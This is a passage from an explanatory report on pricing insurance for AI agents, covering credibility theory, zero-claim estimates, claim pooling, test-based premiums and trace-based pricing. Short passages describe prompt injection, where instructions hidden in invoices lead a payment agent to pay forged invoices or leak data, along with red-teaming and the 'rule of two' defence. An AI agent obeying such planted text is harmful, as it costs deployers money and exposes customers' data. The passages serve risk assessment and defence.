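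The record could also belong to a role, meaning a job with fixed permissions, such as refunding up to $200 and paying approved suppliers up to $5,000 without human approval. If the software company also uses an agent to pay its suppliers within those limits, the insurer would put that agent in the same group as the retailer's and the coding agent in another. Workers' compensation similarly separates roofers from office staff at the same company. But a manager can change an agent's permissions in a minute, and the insurer may not hear about it. Insurers also have no agreed list of roles.

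The best loss history for experience rating is probably the deployer's record, divided by role. Insurers would calculate the class rate and expected losses from all agents in a role, then use the deployer's own claims to adjust the rate. Each entry should also name the product and model version, so that analysts can regroup the claims if either turns out to have a flaw.

Trout and colleagues propose a preliminary list of database fields that includes the model, the product version, the type of harm, the estimated loss and the cause. The list omits the agent's permissions, which analysts would need to sort incidents by role, and the amount of work the agent did, which they would need to turn a count of incidents into a rate.

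### Why usage is a better measure than revenue

Most cyber insurers set premiums by the policyholder's revenue or industry, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. Revenue is easy to check, but it is a poor guide to how much an agent does.

An insurer that measures exposure by revenue can mistake differences in how much businesses use their agents for differences in care. For example, two retailers might have equal sales and equally reliable agents, with one insured claim per million payments. One agent makes 500,000 payments a year, and the other, which is on trial, makes 50,000. Over three years, the first retailer can expect 1.5 claims and the second 0.15, but the insurer would expect the average, about 0.83, from each. The first would appear to have almost twice as many claims as it should, and the second less than a fifth. Experience rating would then penalise the first retailer and reward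 the second, even though neither is more careful.

The same error arises when one firm's usage grows. Trout and colleagues report, from AIUC's experience with its partners, that AI usage typically jumps when a company moves from a trial to full operation. If payments rise tenfold while revenue stays flat, claims will rise too, and an insurer comparing claims with revenue would conclude that the agent had become less safe.

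Insurers would still have to choose a unit of usage. Tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, are convenient because model providers already count them. But reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, can use many times more tokens for a slightly better answer. If the retailer switched to such a model, its measured exposure could multiply even if it issued no more refunds. Providers also count tokens differently. Payments are a better unit for the retailer, and changes to live systems would suit the software company. Neither unit measures how much is at stake, so an insurer would also need to know the value of the payments.

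### An index of incidents per unit of usage

AIUC has tried to measure whether AI is failing less often relative to how much it is used, much as road safety statistics measure deaths per mile driven. Trout and colleagues report that from 2023 to 2025 incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and usage by roughly 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80%.

The incident side is an average of four series, most of them scaled to equal 1 in 2023:

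- reports about generative AI in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on press coverage and volunteers;
- OpenAI's figures on content moderation and on reports to an American child protection centre;
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and on reports to the same centre;
- lawsuits over generative AI.

The usage index averages the number of Google Gemini users, the number of ChatGPT users, daily messages to ChatGPT, tokens processed across the industry, and business spending on access to models, which counts double. By 2025 the incident index was 3.8 and the usage index was 19.3, so the ratio of incidents to usage was about a fifth of its 2023 level.

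AIUC recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two series each time, and it fell clearly in 44 of them. The exception used only the two companies' figures for incidents, which have hardly any data for 2023. One odd series is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but the test does not measure how many incidents went unrecorded. The index would look the same if incidents had grown as fast as usage while the share recorded fell to a fifth of its earlier level. A drop that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the decline. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting to the AI Incident Database is growing. The company figures have the opposite bias, because better detection turns up more violations and the figures include harms that the companies prevented.

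The appendix that describes the index lists other weaknesses. Three yearly figures are too few to establish a statistical trend. The incident data mixes real harms with blocked misuse and unproven allegations, and most of the usage data comes from consumers, although the report is about agents in business. Nobody knows how often AI fails inside companies, and the ratio does not measure how costly the failures are. The one comparison within a single company is also much less encouraging. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only about an eighth.

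Even lawsuits are hard to count. The index uses 173 generative AI suits filed over three years, from a George Washington University database of 411 separate AI cases of all kinds. Elsewhere, the same report cites about 800 consumer suits in 2025 alone.

The index has little bearing on the retailer's premium because banned accounts and copyright suits are not evidence of how often an agent pays forged invoices. An insurer would have no basis for using the index to cut its estimate of the retailer's claims by 80%.

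### Pooling claims and requiring reports

Public incident databases cannot supply a class rate for agents. They rarely if ever give the exact cost of an incident, and they often include broad harms to society for which nobody could sue. Deployers have much more detailed logs, but only of their own systems.

Trout and colleagues want insurers and reinsurers to combine claims, policyholders' private data and public reports in a shared database. They model this on the Closed Claims Project, in which American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists have pooled confidential claims to work out safer practices. The main obstacle is competition, because an insurer with better data in a new market can price risks that its rivals cannot. American antitrust law does not prevent insurers from pooling claims data, yet large cyber insurers formed a data-sharing partnership, CyberAcuView, only in 2021.

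According to Trout and colleagues, hoarding data will be less worthwhile in AI because the data loses its value within months. Shared data would go out of date just as fast. This weakens the comparison with anaesthesia, where an old claim is more likely to describe a procedure still in use. Pooling would still help because it collects more claims before they go out of date. Together, the 300 retailers with the same refund agent would have as many insured claims in a month as one of them has in 25 years.

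CSIS proposes a federal incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, modelled on the system aviation staff use to report safety problems. It calls this the cheapest of its four recommendations and says the others depend on it. Trout and colleagues also favour a voluntary, anonymous database, but doubt that AI developers will voluntarily report near misses that could hurt their reputations. They therefore want governments to require disclosure, but the requirement they recommend covers only severe incidents, so most near misses would go unreported.

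Reviewers of their report objected that, because agents work in so many industries, a reporting system detailed enough to be useful could overburden the firms that have to report. The suggested compromise is to record general types of failure and leave out industry-specific details. That might be enough for safety research, but insurers would lose much of the information they need to tell a refund agent from a coding agent.

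Schwarcz and Wolff make the stronger case for requiring incident reports by law. Cyber insurers tried for more than two decades to collect adequate data themselves and failed, and Schwarcz and Wolff argue that the United States could have required reports twenty years earlier. The value of such a law to insurers would depend partly on who can see the reports. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents from some deployments and model providers, but only regulators will see much of that data.

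A duty to report also cannot apply until a company knows what happened. In the Medicare case, it could have shortened the four weeks or more between OpenAI's internal record of the breach and its email to the agency, but it would not have shortened the weeks before that, when the evidence sat unexamined among billions of agent runs.

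## How much weight a thin record deserves

Suppose the furniture retailer's loss history is complete and correct. It has three years of activity and one insured claim. The insurer still has to decide how far that record should move the premium away from the class rate. Actuaries, who do the mathematics of insurance, express the answer as a weight between 0 and 1 called credibility, or Z:

new estimate = Z × the policyholder's own record + (1 − Z) × the class rate.

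Mahler and Dean's *Credibility* (2001), a textbook chapter for actuaries, gives the example of a driver who had three accidents in five years, or 0.6 a year, when the class average is 0.2. The driver's true rate is probably below 0.6, because good drivers can have bad luck, but above 0.2, because bad drivers do have more accidents. Z, the weight given to the driver's own record, determines where between the two the best estimate falls.

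### How many claims it takes for luck to average out

Mowbray asked in *How Extensive a Payroll Exposure Is Necessary* (1914) how much data an insurer needs before it can rely on a rate calculated from claims. He called a rate dependable if it was very likely to be within a chosen distance of the true one. Actuaries now call this approach limited-fluctuation credibility and give a record full weight (Z = 1) if it passes the test.

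A common version of the test requires the number of claims to be within 5% of its true average with 90% probability. Suppose claims happen independently and at a steady rate, with a true average of n over the period. The count then follows a Poisson distribution, and its standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is √n. With 100 expected claims, the count is typically off by 10, or 10%. With 10,000 it is typically off by 100, or 1%. When n is large, the distribution is close to a normal curve, on which 90% of outcomes fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average. The record therefore just passes the test when

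0.05 × n = 1.645 × √n, so n = (1.645 / 0.05)² = 1,082 claims.

Insurers often use this number, but Longley-Cook points out in *An Introduction to Credibility Theory* that the choice of 5% and 90% is arbitrary. Allowing an error of 10% lowers the standard to 271 claims, and allowing only 2.5% raises it to 4,326. Longley-Cook also warns that too high a standard makes premiums slow to respond when accident conditions change, which would be a serious drawback for AI agents.

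The retailer averages one insured claim every two years, so it would take about 2,160 years to reach 1,082 claims. Even that many claims would only establish how often it has them. Total cost is harder to estimate because claims also differ in size, so actuaries multiply the standard by 1 + CV², where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of claim sizes divided by their average. In a workshop handout from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2011), a CV of 1.5 raises the standard from 1,082 claims to about 3,517. The retailer has four forged invoices at $30,000 for every bad weekend at $500,000, so its CV is 1.52 and its standard is about 3,570 claims, which would take more than 7,000 years to reach.

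A record that falls short of the standard gets partial weight under the square-root rule:

Z = √(expected claims / claims needed for full weight).

This choice of Z shrinks the record's contribution until it fluctuates no more than a fully credible record would. Over three years the retailer can expect 1.5 insured claims, so Z is √(1.5 / 3,570), or about 2%. Three years without a claim would earn it a 2% discount. The workers' compensation formula produced a 22% discount for the same record, but that figure used invented values for the ballast and W.

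An insurer needs far more exposure to estimate the rate of rare events than of common ones. Mowbray used hypothetical accident rates for California, in which a worker had a 5.5% chance of a temporary disability and a 0.06% chance of a fatal accident each year. To get within 10% of the true rate with 90% probability, an insurer would need to observe 4,605 workers for temporary disabilities and 448,264 for deaths.

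### Telling real differences from luck

The square-root rule ignores how much policyholders differ in risk. It would give the retailer's record the same 2% weight whether all retailers' agents were equally risky or some were ten times as risky as others. But if they were all equally risky, the record would deserve no weight, because any difference in claims would be luck.

Whitney made this point in *The Theory of Experience Rating* (1918) and proposed the weight Z = Pn / (Pn + K), where Pn is the number of accidents expected from the policyholder and K depends on how much the members of a class really differ. NCCI's formula has the same form. It gives primary losses a weight of E / (E + B), where the ballast, B, replaces K.

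To reach this result, Whitney had to assume that the true risks within a class follow a normal curve. In 1967 the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann, in *Experience Rating and Credibility*, derived a similar formula without assuming any particular distribution. Bühlmann considered estimates of the form a + b × (the policyholder's average result) and looked for the a and b that minimise the expected squared error. The best b is

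Z = n / (n + k),

where n is the number of years observed and

k = (average variance within one policyholder's results) / (variance between policyholders' true averages).

The top of this fraction measures how much one policyholder's results vary from year to year by luck, while its risk stays the same. The bottom measures how much underlying risk differs between policyholders. If results are mostly luck, k is large and the record gets little weight. When n equals k, Z is one half, so k is the number of years after which a policyholder's record gets as much weight as the class rate.

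Mahler and Dean illustrate this with dice. A bag holds 60 four-sided dice, 30 six-sided and 10 eight-sided. Someone draws one, rolls it and reports the result, and the task is to predict the next roll of the same die. The average roll across the whole bag is 3. The variance within a die averages 2.15 and the variance between the dice's true averages is 0.45, so k is 4.8. One roll gets a weight of 17%, ten rolls get 68% and a hundred get 95%. If the first roll is a 5, the prediction for the next rises from 3 to 3.35.

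But a roll of 5 also rules out a four-sided die, and a prediction that used that fact would be 3.7. Bühlmann's formula leaves it out because it uses only the average of the results. The formula could leave out useful information about agents in the same way. If the retailer's agent pays a forged invoice because it follows instructions hidden in documents, that one incident may reveal more about its risk than the claim count does. An underwriter could learn this from the incident report, which the formula doesn't use.

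k also depends on what the insurer is trying to predict. In an invented example, Mahler and Dean weigh four years of one policyholder's record against the group average. When they predict the number of claims, k is 7.1 and the record gets a weight of 36%, but when they predict the total cost of claims, k is 83 and the same record gets less than 5%. An insurer may therefore learn fairly soon which agents have more incidents, but still know little about which will cost more.

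### What five clean years are worth

A hypothetical class of agents averages 0.2 insured claims per agent-year (one agent working for one year). Some deployers are more careful than others, so each has its own true claim rate. We assume those rates follow a gamma distribution, a curve often used for quantities that cannot be negative. Two numbers, α and β, define the curve, which has an average of α/β and a variance of α/β².

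With α = 2 and β = 10, the average is 0.2 and the variance between deployers is 0.02. Each deployer's claims follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average, so the variance within a deployer averages 0.2. Dividing 0.2 by 0.02 gives k = 10. The class rate, the insurer's prior estimate before it sees any of the deployer's claims, therefore carries as much weight as ten agent-years of the deployer's own experience.

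After a deployer has been insured for a while, Bayes' theorem gives a new gamma curve for its rate. As *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter in an open actuarial textbook, shows, the insurer only has to add the deployer's claims to α and its years to β:

new estimate = (α + claims) / (β + years).

Five agent-years without a claim give an estimate of (2 + 0) / (10 + 5) = 0.133 claims per agent-year. Bühlmann's formula gives the same answer. Z, the weight on the agent's own record, is 5 / (5 + 10), or one third, so the estimate is one third of the observed rate of 0 plus two thirds of the prior mean of 0.2.

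| Record | Z | New estimate, claims per agent-year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 agent-years, no claims | 0.33 | 0.133 |
| 5 agent-years, one claim | 0.33 | 0.200 |
| 5 agent-years, two claims | 0.33 | 0.267 |
| 20 agent-years, no claims | 0.67 | 0.067 |
| 100 agent-years, no claims | 0.91 | 0.018 |

Five clean years lower the estimate by only a third because about 44% of the deployers in this class would have such a record, including many with risky agents.

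The result depends heavily on k. If deployers were nearly alike and k were 100, five clean years would lower the estimate by only 5%, to 0.19. If they differed widely and k were 2.5, the estimate would fall by two thirds, to 0.067. An insurer can estimate k if it has claim counts for many policyholders. In an example from Mahler and Dean, a large group of policyholders has a mean of 0.652 claims and a variance of 0.989. If they all had the same true rate, the variance would also be about 0.652, so the remaining 0.337 comes from differences in their true rates, and k is 0.652 / 0.337, or 1.9 years. Without such data, actuaries choose k by judgement, as insurers of AI agents would have to now.

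Bailey and Simon, in *An Actuarial Note on the Credibility of Experience*, measured how much weight a clean record deserves, using claims from nearly every car insurer in Canada for 1957 and 1958. Their largest class, cars used for pleasure with no male driver under 25, averaged 0.087 claims a year. Cars in that class with at least three claim-free years went on to have 8.0% fewer claims than the class average, so three clean years had a credibility of 8.0%. The credibility was 6.8% for two clean years and 4.6% for one.

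Bühlmann's formula fits the one-year figure if k is about 21, but it then predicts nearly 13% for three years, compared with the actual 8%. Bailey and Simon attribute part of the gap to drivers entering and leaving the class. They argue that the rest arises either because a driver's risk changes over time or because a few drivers are much more accident-prone than the others. If risks change, older years are weaker evidence about the present.

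Clean records also had less credibility, relative to claim frequency, in the four more narrowly defined classes. Drivers within a narrow class are more alike, so the class rate already accounts for much of what their own records would show. The same would probably happen if insurers grouped agents by role. A class rate for agents that refund up to $200 would be more accurate than one for all agents, and a deployer's own claims record would add less information.

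### When nothing has happened yet

At a class rate of 0.2, an insurer can expect some claims within a few years, but for rare, severe losses the whole record may be empty. Suppose an agent with access to a large company's payment system could lose $50 million in a single failure, and no such loss has happened in E agent-years.

If the true rate is λ losses per agent-year, the chance of seeing none in E independent agent-years is e^(−λE), where e is about 2.718. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies

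e^(−λE) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / E, or about 3 / E.

This is the 95% upper bound on the rate, often called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication. With 95% confidence, a surgeon with 100 successful operations can rule out only complication rates above 3%.

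Likewise, an insurer with 100 clean agent-years cannot exclude a loss rate of 3% a year, and it needs about 3,000 to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The expected cost of the $50 million loss is $1.5 million a year at 3% and $50,000 at 1 in 1,000.

| True yearly rate | Expected cost per agent-year | Chance that 100 agent-years are clean | Chance that 3,000 agent-years are clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
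| 3% | $1,500,000 | 5% | almost none |
| 1% | $500,000 | 37% | almost none |
| 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 | 90% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5,000 | 99% | 74% |

A hundred agent-years without a loss are only about two and a half times as likely if the annual loss rate is 1 in 1,000 as if it is 1 in 100, although the higher rate calls for ten times the premium. The same record provides almost no evidence about whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

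The upper bound is the highest failure rate that the record has not ruled out. The true rate is probably much lower, so a cautious insurer that charges for the bound is probably charging too much. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a paper from the University of Strathclyde, warns that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose the insurer worries about three different $50 million failures and has seen none of them in the same 100 agent-years. Each failure has a bound of 3%, and adding the three gives 9%. But since none of the three has occurred, the bound on their combined rate is still 3%.

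Drug regulators face a similar problem. According to the review *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance uses the rule of three to assign a frequency to some side effects that did not appear in trials, and this can overstate the true frequency. Regulators still prefer it to calculating a frequency from voluntary reports. An insurer should be equally wary of calculating a loss rate from a voluntary database of AI incidents.

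Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, also warn that using the upper bound to be conservative can backfire when a decision depends on it. They recommend stating what is already known as a prior and using the full range of rates that remain plausible after the clean record. Even a prior meant to express ignorance has to be chosen, since two common ones give rates of 1% and 0.5% after 100 clean agent-years, or expected costs of $500,000 and $250,000.

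With a prior based on real information, the clean record may hardly matter. Suppose one insurer starts from a rate of 1 in 1,000 and gives that estimate the weight of 1,000 agent-years of experience. After 100 clean agent-years, its expected cost falls from $50,000 to about $45,000. A competitor starts from 1 in 100 and gives that estimate the weight of 100 agent-years, so its expected cost falls from $500,000 to $250,000. Both have used the same record correctly, yet the competitor would still charge more than five times as much. Almost all of the difference comes from their starting estimates, so the reasons for those estimates matter far more than the clean record.

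### What pooling can and cannot fix

Pooling claims from many deployers works well for small, common losses. The retailer averages 0.4 insured forged-invoice claims a year, with a standard deviation more than one and a half times that average. The 300 retailers that use the same refund agent together average about 120 such claims a year, with a standard deviation of 9% of that average. If an insurer will accept an error of 10%, the pool collects the necessary 271 claims in a little over two years, while one retailer would need almost 680 years.

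This gives the insurer a sound class rate and enough data to estimate k, but it does not make any one retailer's record longer. The insurer would know quite accurately how often a typical refund agent pays a forged invoice, but it would still have to judge whether this retailer is better or worse than typical from only about one such claim every two or three years.

Pooling helps much less with the $50 million loss. If 300 deployers each run one agent that could cause it, they need ten years without a loss to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Whitney observed that fires are too rare for one property's record to be of much value, so fire insurers relied on the record of the class. Severe agent failures may be too rare for even the class's record to be useful.

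The pooled deployers also have to be similar. Longley-Cook explains that combining data from insurers that operate differently does not make the data more credible for setting an overall rate. Credibility also depends on what the data is used for. Fire records from Oregon, for example, are better evidence for fire rates in Oregon than in Pennsylvania. This is another reason to divide agents' claims by role.

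Actuaries can also make a record more reliable by leaving out its largest claims. Bühlmann describes a calculation by Marcel Derron that measures how much credibility improves when an insurer excludes the largest claim. Whitney's committee also left out the part of catastrophic losses above a certain amount. But the remaining record is a more reliable guide only to ordinary losses. The insurer still has to charge for the large ones and must base that charge on something else.

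### Independence and sameness

These calculations all assume that losses are independent, meaning that one policyholder's claim does not make another's more likely. The 3,000 agent-years in the rule of three have to be 3,000 separate chances for something to go wrong. If the agents share a model, one flaw could affect them all at once, and the record would then contain much less evidence than its size suggests.

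The calculations also assume that each policyholder's risk stays the same over time. Bühlmann distinguishes this from assuming that all policyholders have the same risk, which the formula does not need because k measures how much they differ. The Bühlmann-Straub model, an extension that *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* also covers, allows the amount of activity to change. If a company's fleet grows from 9 vehicles to 15, the actuary counts vehicle-years instead of years. An insurer could count the retailer's payments in the same way as its business grows. But Bühlmann-Straub still assumes that the risk per vehicle, or per payment, is constant, and a new version of the agent's model could change that risk overnight. In Mahler and Dean's dice game, this would be like putting the die back and drawing another, so the earlier rolls would no longer be evidence about the die being rolled.

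Mowbray and Whitney both said that their methods do not cover catastrophes. Mowbray's test uses the normal curve, which makes a catastrophic loss seem almost impossible, so a rate can pass the test without including any allowance for one. Mowbray therefore advised against using the test for industries such as coal mining and blasting unless it was greatly modified.

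## Pricing from tests and traces when claims are missing

When a deployer has no useful claims record, almost the whole premium depends on the insurer's starting estimate. The insurer can base that estimate on losses from similar mistakes by people or ordinary software, on expert judgement, on the safeguards around the agent, or on tests of how often the agent fails. It could also use traces, which are logs of each step an agent takes.

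Much of the market does not use tests or traces to price AI coverage. *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, an article by the consultant Joerg Proeve in Insurance Thought Leadership, describes standard technology errors and omissions policies with an AI endorsement added. Insurers price these policies by revenue, headcount, industry and earlier claims, as they would for any software company, without assessing the AI.

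### Similar losses, expert judgement and safeguards

Data from other fields make it easier to estimate how much an agent's mistake will cost than how often it will happen. An agent that leaks customers' bank details leaves a retailer with much the same legal bills as an employee who leaks them. Trout and colleagues make the same point about copyright, defamation and bad financial advice. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) gathered 31 public losses, mostly from software failures and cyberattacks, to check whether their assumed claim sizes were plausible. The list includes the $812 that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline and the $460 million that Knight Capital lost in 2012 when faulty trading software placed unintended orders.

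Even the cost of a mistake does not always carry over from people to agents, because agents work faster. An employee who misreads a refund rule might issue thirty wrong refunds in a day, while the retailer's agent issued thousands over a weekend.

Public complaints don't help an insurer estimate how often agents misbehave. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 user reports of misbehavior, which the site presents as unverified, but it doesn't count the tasks that agents finished without trouble. An automated classifier rated 3.4% of the reports severe and 40.7% negligible.

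Expert judgement usually takes the form of scenarios. An underwriter might ask the retailer's engineers how often someone could enter a wrong refund rule, how long it would go unnoticed and what it would cost. If they expect one bad weekend in ten years, the insurer's expected cost is $50,000 a year. If they expect one in five years, it is $100,000. A few years of claims could not show which estimate is right. Zhu notes in *Insurance of Agentic AI* (2026) that cyber insurers also relied on scenarios before they had much claims data. Zhu would make autonomy one of the main rating factors, because the same model is a modest risk when it drafts text for a person to check and a much larger one when it controls payments. That is plausible, but Zhu has no claims data to show how much higher the premium for an autonomous agent should be.

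Schedule rating turns such judgements into fixed discounts and surcharges. Trout and colleagues note that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for good security. For agents, Trout and colleagues would reward stronger defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. Some defences keep data and instructions apart by design, so text in an invoice cannot change what the agent does. Others look for suspicious text, and a creative attacker can get past them.

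An underwriter could check whether an agent follows a safeguard called the "rule of two", which allows it at most two of three powers: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. The furniture retailer's agent has all three, since it reads strangers' invoices, sees customers' details and sends money. Someone who hides instructions in an invoice could therefore use the agent to steal data or money.

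The fire schedule that Trout and colleagues want to copy scores communities from 0 to 105.5 on their fire services and water supply. They argue that discounts based on such schedules exist because the schedules work, and cite an estimate that updated building codes save $11 for every $1 spent. That estimate is evidence that building codes prevent damage, but it does not show that a score for an AI agent would predict claims.

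Insurers also need to verify that applicants have the safeguards they report. Cyber insurers used to ask whether applicants had multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Insurance Thought Leadership informally estimates that half of those who said yes had not set it up properly. Insurers began to check only after the ransomware wave of 2020 and 2021.

### A premium formula that uses test results

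Trout and colleagues combine these sources in one formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin).

The first three terms give the expected loss. The table applies the formula to the furniture retailer, with invented values for the last four terms.

| Term | Where the number comes from | Retailer |
| --- | --- | --- |
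| Severity | Incident data and similar losses, with red teaming for the worst cases | $124,000 |
| Probability of a claim per unit of exposure | Performance evaluations | 1 per million transactions |
| Exposure | Telemetry, meaning automatic usage data | 500,000 transactions |
| System specifications | Safeguards and design | 0.90 |
| Sector | How costly errors are in that industry | 0.95 |
| Accumulation loading | Estimates of losses that hit many policies at once | 1.15 |
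| Profit margin | The insurer's choice | 10% |

The expected loss is $62,000 and the premium is about $67,700. An insurer would have to charge more, because the formula leaves out office costs, commission and taxes.

A performance evaluation gives the agent realistic tasks and counts its failures. Suppose a tester sends the retailer's agent 1,000 forged invoices and it pays ten of them, a failure rate of 1%. To estimate claim frequency from this, the insurer also needs to know how many forged invoices arrive in a year. If there are 40, it can expect 0.4 such claims a year, with a total expected cost of $12,000 a year. The test might take a day, whereas establishing that figure from the retailer's own claims would take centuries. But the insurer still has to get the number of forged invoices from the retailer's records or guess it, and any error in that number changes the expected cost in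 proportion.

This test also doesn't measure the risk of a weekend of wrong refunds, which makes up four-fifths of the insurer's expected cost. To assess that risk, a tester would have to enter a wrong refund rule on purpose and see how long the system took to catch it, a method called chaos testing. The result would help estimate how much the mistake could cost, but not how often an employee would make it.

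Insurers can use red teaming to estimate how severe the largest losses could be. Testers attack the agent and record the worst outcome they can cause, such as the largest payment they can divert. If sustained attacks never divert more than $5,000, the insurer has some reason to expect smaller losses. But failed attacks are weak evidence about what attackers with more time or better methods could do. A bank limit that blocks any payment above $5,000 is much stronger evidence, because it holds even if someone takes over the agent.

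Insurers can measure exposure with telemetry, which Trout and colleagues compare to the devices that record how much and how well a customer drives. Model providers could tell an insurer how much a deployer uses its agent, which model version it runs, whether its content filters are on, how often the agent takes high-impact actions, and whether people approve those actions when they should. This depends on providers and deployers agreeing to share the data.

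Trout and colleagues give two reasons to prefer tests to tables of past claims. The first is that tests are specific to the system, whereas industry-wide claims data averages over agents with very different safeguards. This is a strong argument, because a refund agent with a $200 ceiling and one with a $2,000 ceiling can differ greatly in risk before either has had a claim. The second is that tests examine the current system, while claims describe earlier versions. This advantage is more limited, because a test in January predicts losses in November only if neither the agent nor its attackers change much. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to repeat the tests, for example every quarter.

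The formula could count one safeguard twice. Suppose a check on suppliers' bank details halves the number of forged invoices the agent pays in tests. The probability term already includes that improvement, so a further discount under system specifications would count it a second time.

As claims arrive, insurers could include them by using the test-based estimate instead of the class rate in the credibility formula. If the test-based estimate is 0.3 claims per agent-year and five years without claims get a weight of one third, the new estimate is 0.2. Good tests would also reduce the weight that a deployer's own claims should get, just as narrower classes do.

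### Pricing one task from its trace

Xu and colleagues propose pricing insurance by the episode rather than by the year. An episode is one task that an agent does for one customer, and the insurer would price it together with its trace, the assets at risk and the terms of the policy. They reason that the same command can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a financial firm's live systems, so an insurer cannot price an agent from the name of its model.

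Their method sorts each action in the trace into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting. It uses fixed rules for this instead of a language model's judgement, so that a customer or claims adjuster can check the result. It then scores the action on five features:

- irreversibility (α), from 0 for reading a file to 0.9 for a completed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion;
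- blast radius (β), or how much the action could affect;
- uncertainty (γ) about whether it is the right action;
- timing (δ), or where in the task it comes;
- attribution (ε), or how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused a loss.

The action's risk score is

r = α × [w₁σ(β) + w₂γ + w₃δ + w₄ε],

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the weights w depend on the kind of work. Because α multiplies everything else, an action that changes nothing scores zero, however uncertain the agent was.

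The score for the whole trace, R, is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average among the riskiest actions, so one dangerous step still counts among many harmless ones. The estimated chance of failure is p = σ(6R − 3). To get the expected claim, the method multiplies p by the likely insured cost after the deductible and limit, then reduces it for any share the customer bears and for weak evidence that the agent was responsible. The premium is

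premium = (1 + θ) × expected claim + λ × CVaR₉₅,

where θ is a proportional loading, CVaR₉₅ is the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes, and λ determines how much the insurer charges for that tail.

In a worked example called DataSync, a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates and then runs a migration (a bulk change to the records) on a live database.

| Action | Action score | Estimated chance of failure so far |
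| --- | --- | --- |
| Six searches and file reads | 0 | 4.7% |
| Edit to the date code | 0.081 | 5.9% |
| Test run | 0 | 5.9% |
| Migration of the live database | 0.621 | 22.6% |
| Final check | 0 | 22.1% |

The migration scores so high because it overwrites live records and the agent had not done a trial run. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. Xu and colleagues put CVaR₉₅ at about $18,327. They charge 1.05 times the expected loss (θ = 0.05), plus 0.3 times CVaR₉₅ (λ = 0.3) and $50 for administration, which gives a premium of $12,324.

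Two of these figures look wrong. The paper defines the riskiest actions as the top 20%, or two of the ten, but the example uses only the migration. Averaging the top two would lower the estimated chance of failure to about 13%. The tail figure also seems too low. If a loss averaging $29,200 happens 22% of the time, the worst 5% of outcomes must average at least $29,200, which would raise the premium to about $15,600. The example explains the method well enough, but its price is not reliable.

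Either price is far too high for a small repair, since the paper assumes an engineer could review the work for $80. Xu and colleagues therefore use the same scores to decide when a person should review an action.

An insurer has to agree a price before the work starts, when there is no trace yet. The proposal is to set rates from completed traces of similar tasks and let the price change during the task under terms agreed in advance. In DataSync, the price after the migration would be almost five times the starting price. This resembles experience rating but uses a record of past actions instead of past claims. The furniture retailer has one insured claim every two years but hundreds of thousands of logged payments, so the insurer would have much more data to work with. That data is useful only if actions that look risky are correlated with actual losses.

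Xu and colleagues also prove when traces can improve a price. Let Y be the cost of a claim, X the product, and Z the product together with the customer and trace. Moving from the best price based on X to the best price based on Z reduces the average squared error by

E[Var(E[Y | Z] | X)],

which is the variance in expected cost among customers who use the same product. If they all have the same expected cost, traces add nothing. A second result concerns how many episodes an insurer needs before it can estimate these differences, and the number grows with the number of features in the traces. A role with fixed permissions keeps that number manageable, while an unrestricted agent does not. This is a statistical reason to group agents by role.

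### What the experiments found

Xu and colleagues ran their main experiment on a simulated portfolio of 25,000 episodes and assumed the size of every loss. A single price for everyone differed from the true expected loss by about $17,700 on average, compared with $569 for prices based on traces.

The assumptions about the four types of task account for much of that improvement:

| Task | Chance of a claim | Average claim | Expected cost per episode |
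| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial | 15% | $501,000 | $75,200 |
| Coding | 12% | $24,300 | $2,900 |
| Web and customer support | 10% | $13,400 | $1,300 |
| Documents | 7% | $4,100 | $300 |

The average is about $19,900. Charging everyone that amount would overcharge the three cheaper types of task by $17,000 to $19,600 and undercharge financial work by about $55,000, which matches the cross-subsidies the paper reports. An insurer could remove much of this error without reading any traces by charging each type of task its own rate.

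The simulation also made the traces unusually informative, because it drew each episode's true chance of failure and then generated the trace from that number with a little random noise. The rank correlation between the estimated and true chances was 0.95, where 1 would mean identical order. The $569 error therefore mostly shows that the method can recover a number the simulation had built into the traces.

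Real traces are much less informative. Xu and colleagues scored 5,000 traces from SWE-smith, a collection of coding-agent runs, and checked whether the scores predicted which tasks failed. The method scored a failed task higher than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 68% for a neural network trained on the same kind of data. Failed coding tasks are also very different from insurance claims, since most cause little financial loss.

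In another experiment, Xu and colleagues assigned imaginary customers and losses to 1,000 real SWE-smith traces. Intervening when the expected saving exceeded the cost of review cut CVaR₉₅ by 72%, to $3,069, and affected 18.8% of episodes. Intervening at every dangerous type of action affected more episodes (25.7%) but cut CVaR₉₅ only to $5,018. More accurate pricing alone did not reduce tail losses, because a premium pays for a loss without preventing it. The 72% reduction depends on an assumption about how much of a loss each intervention prevents.

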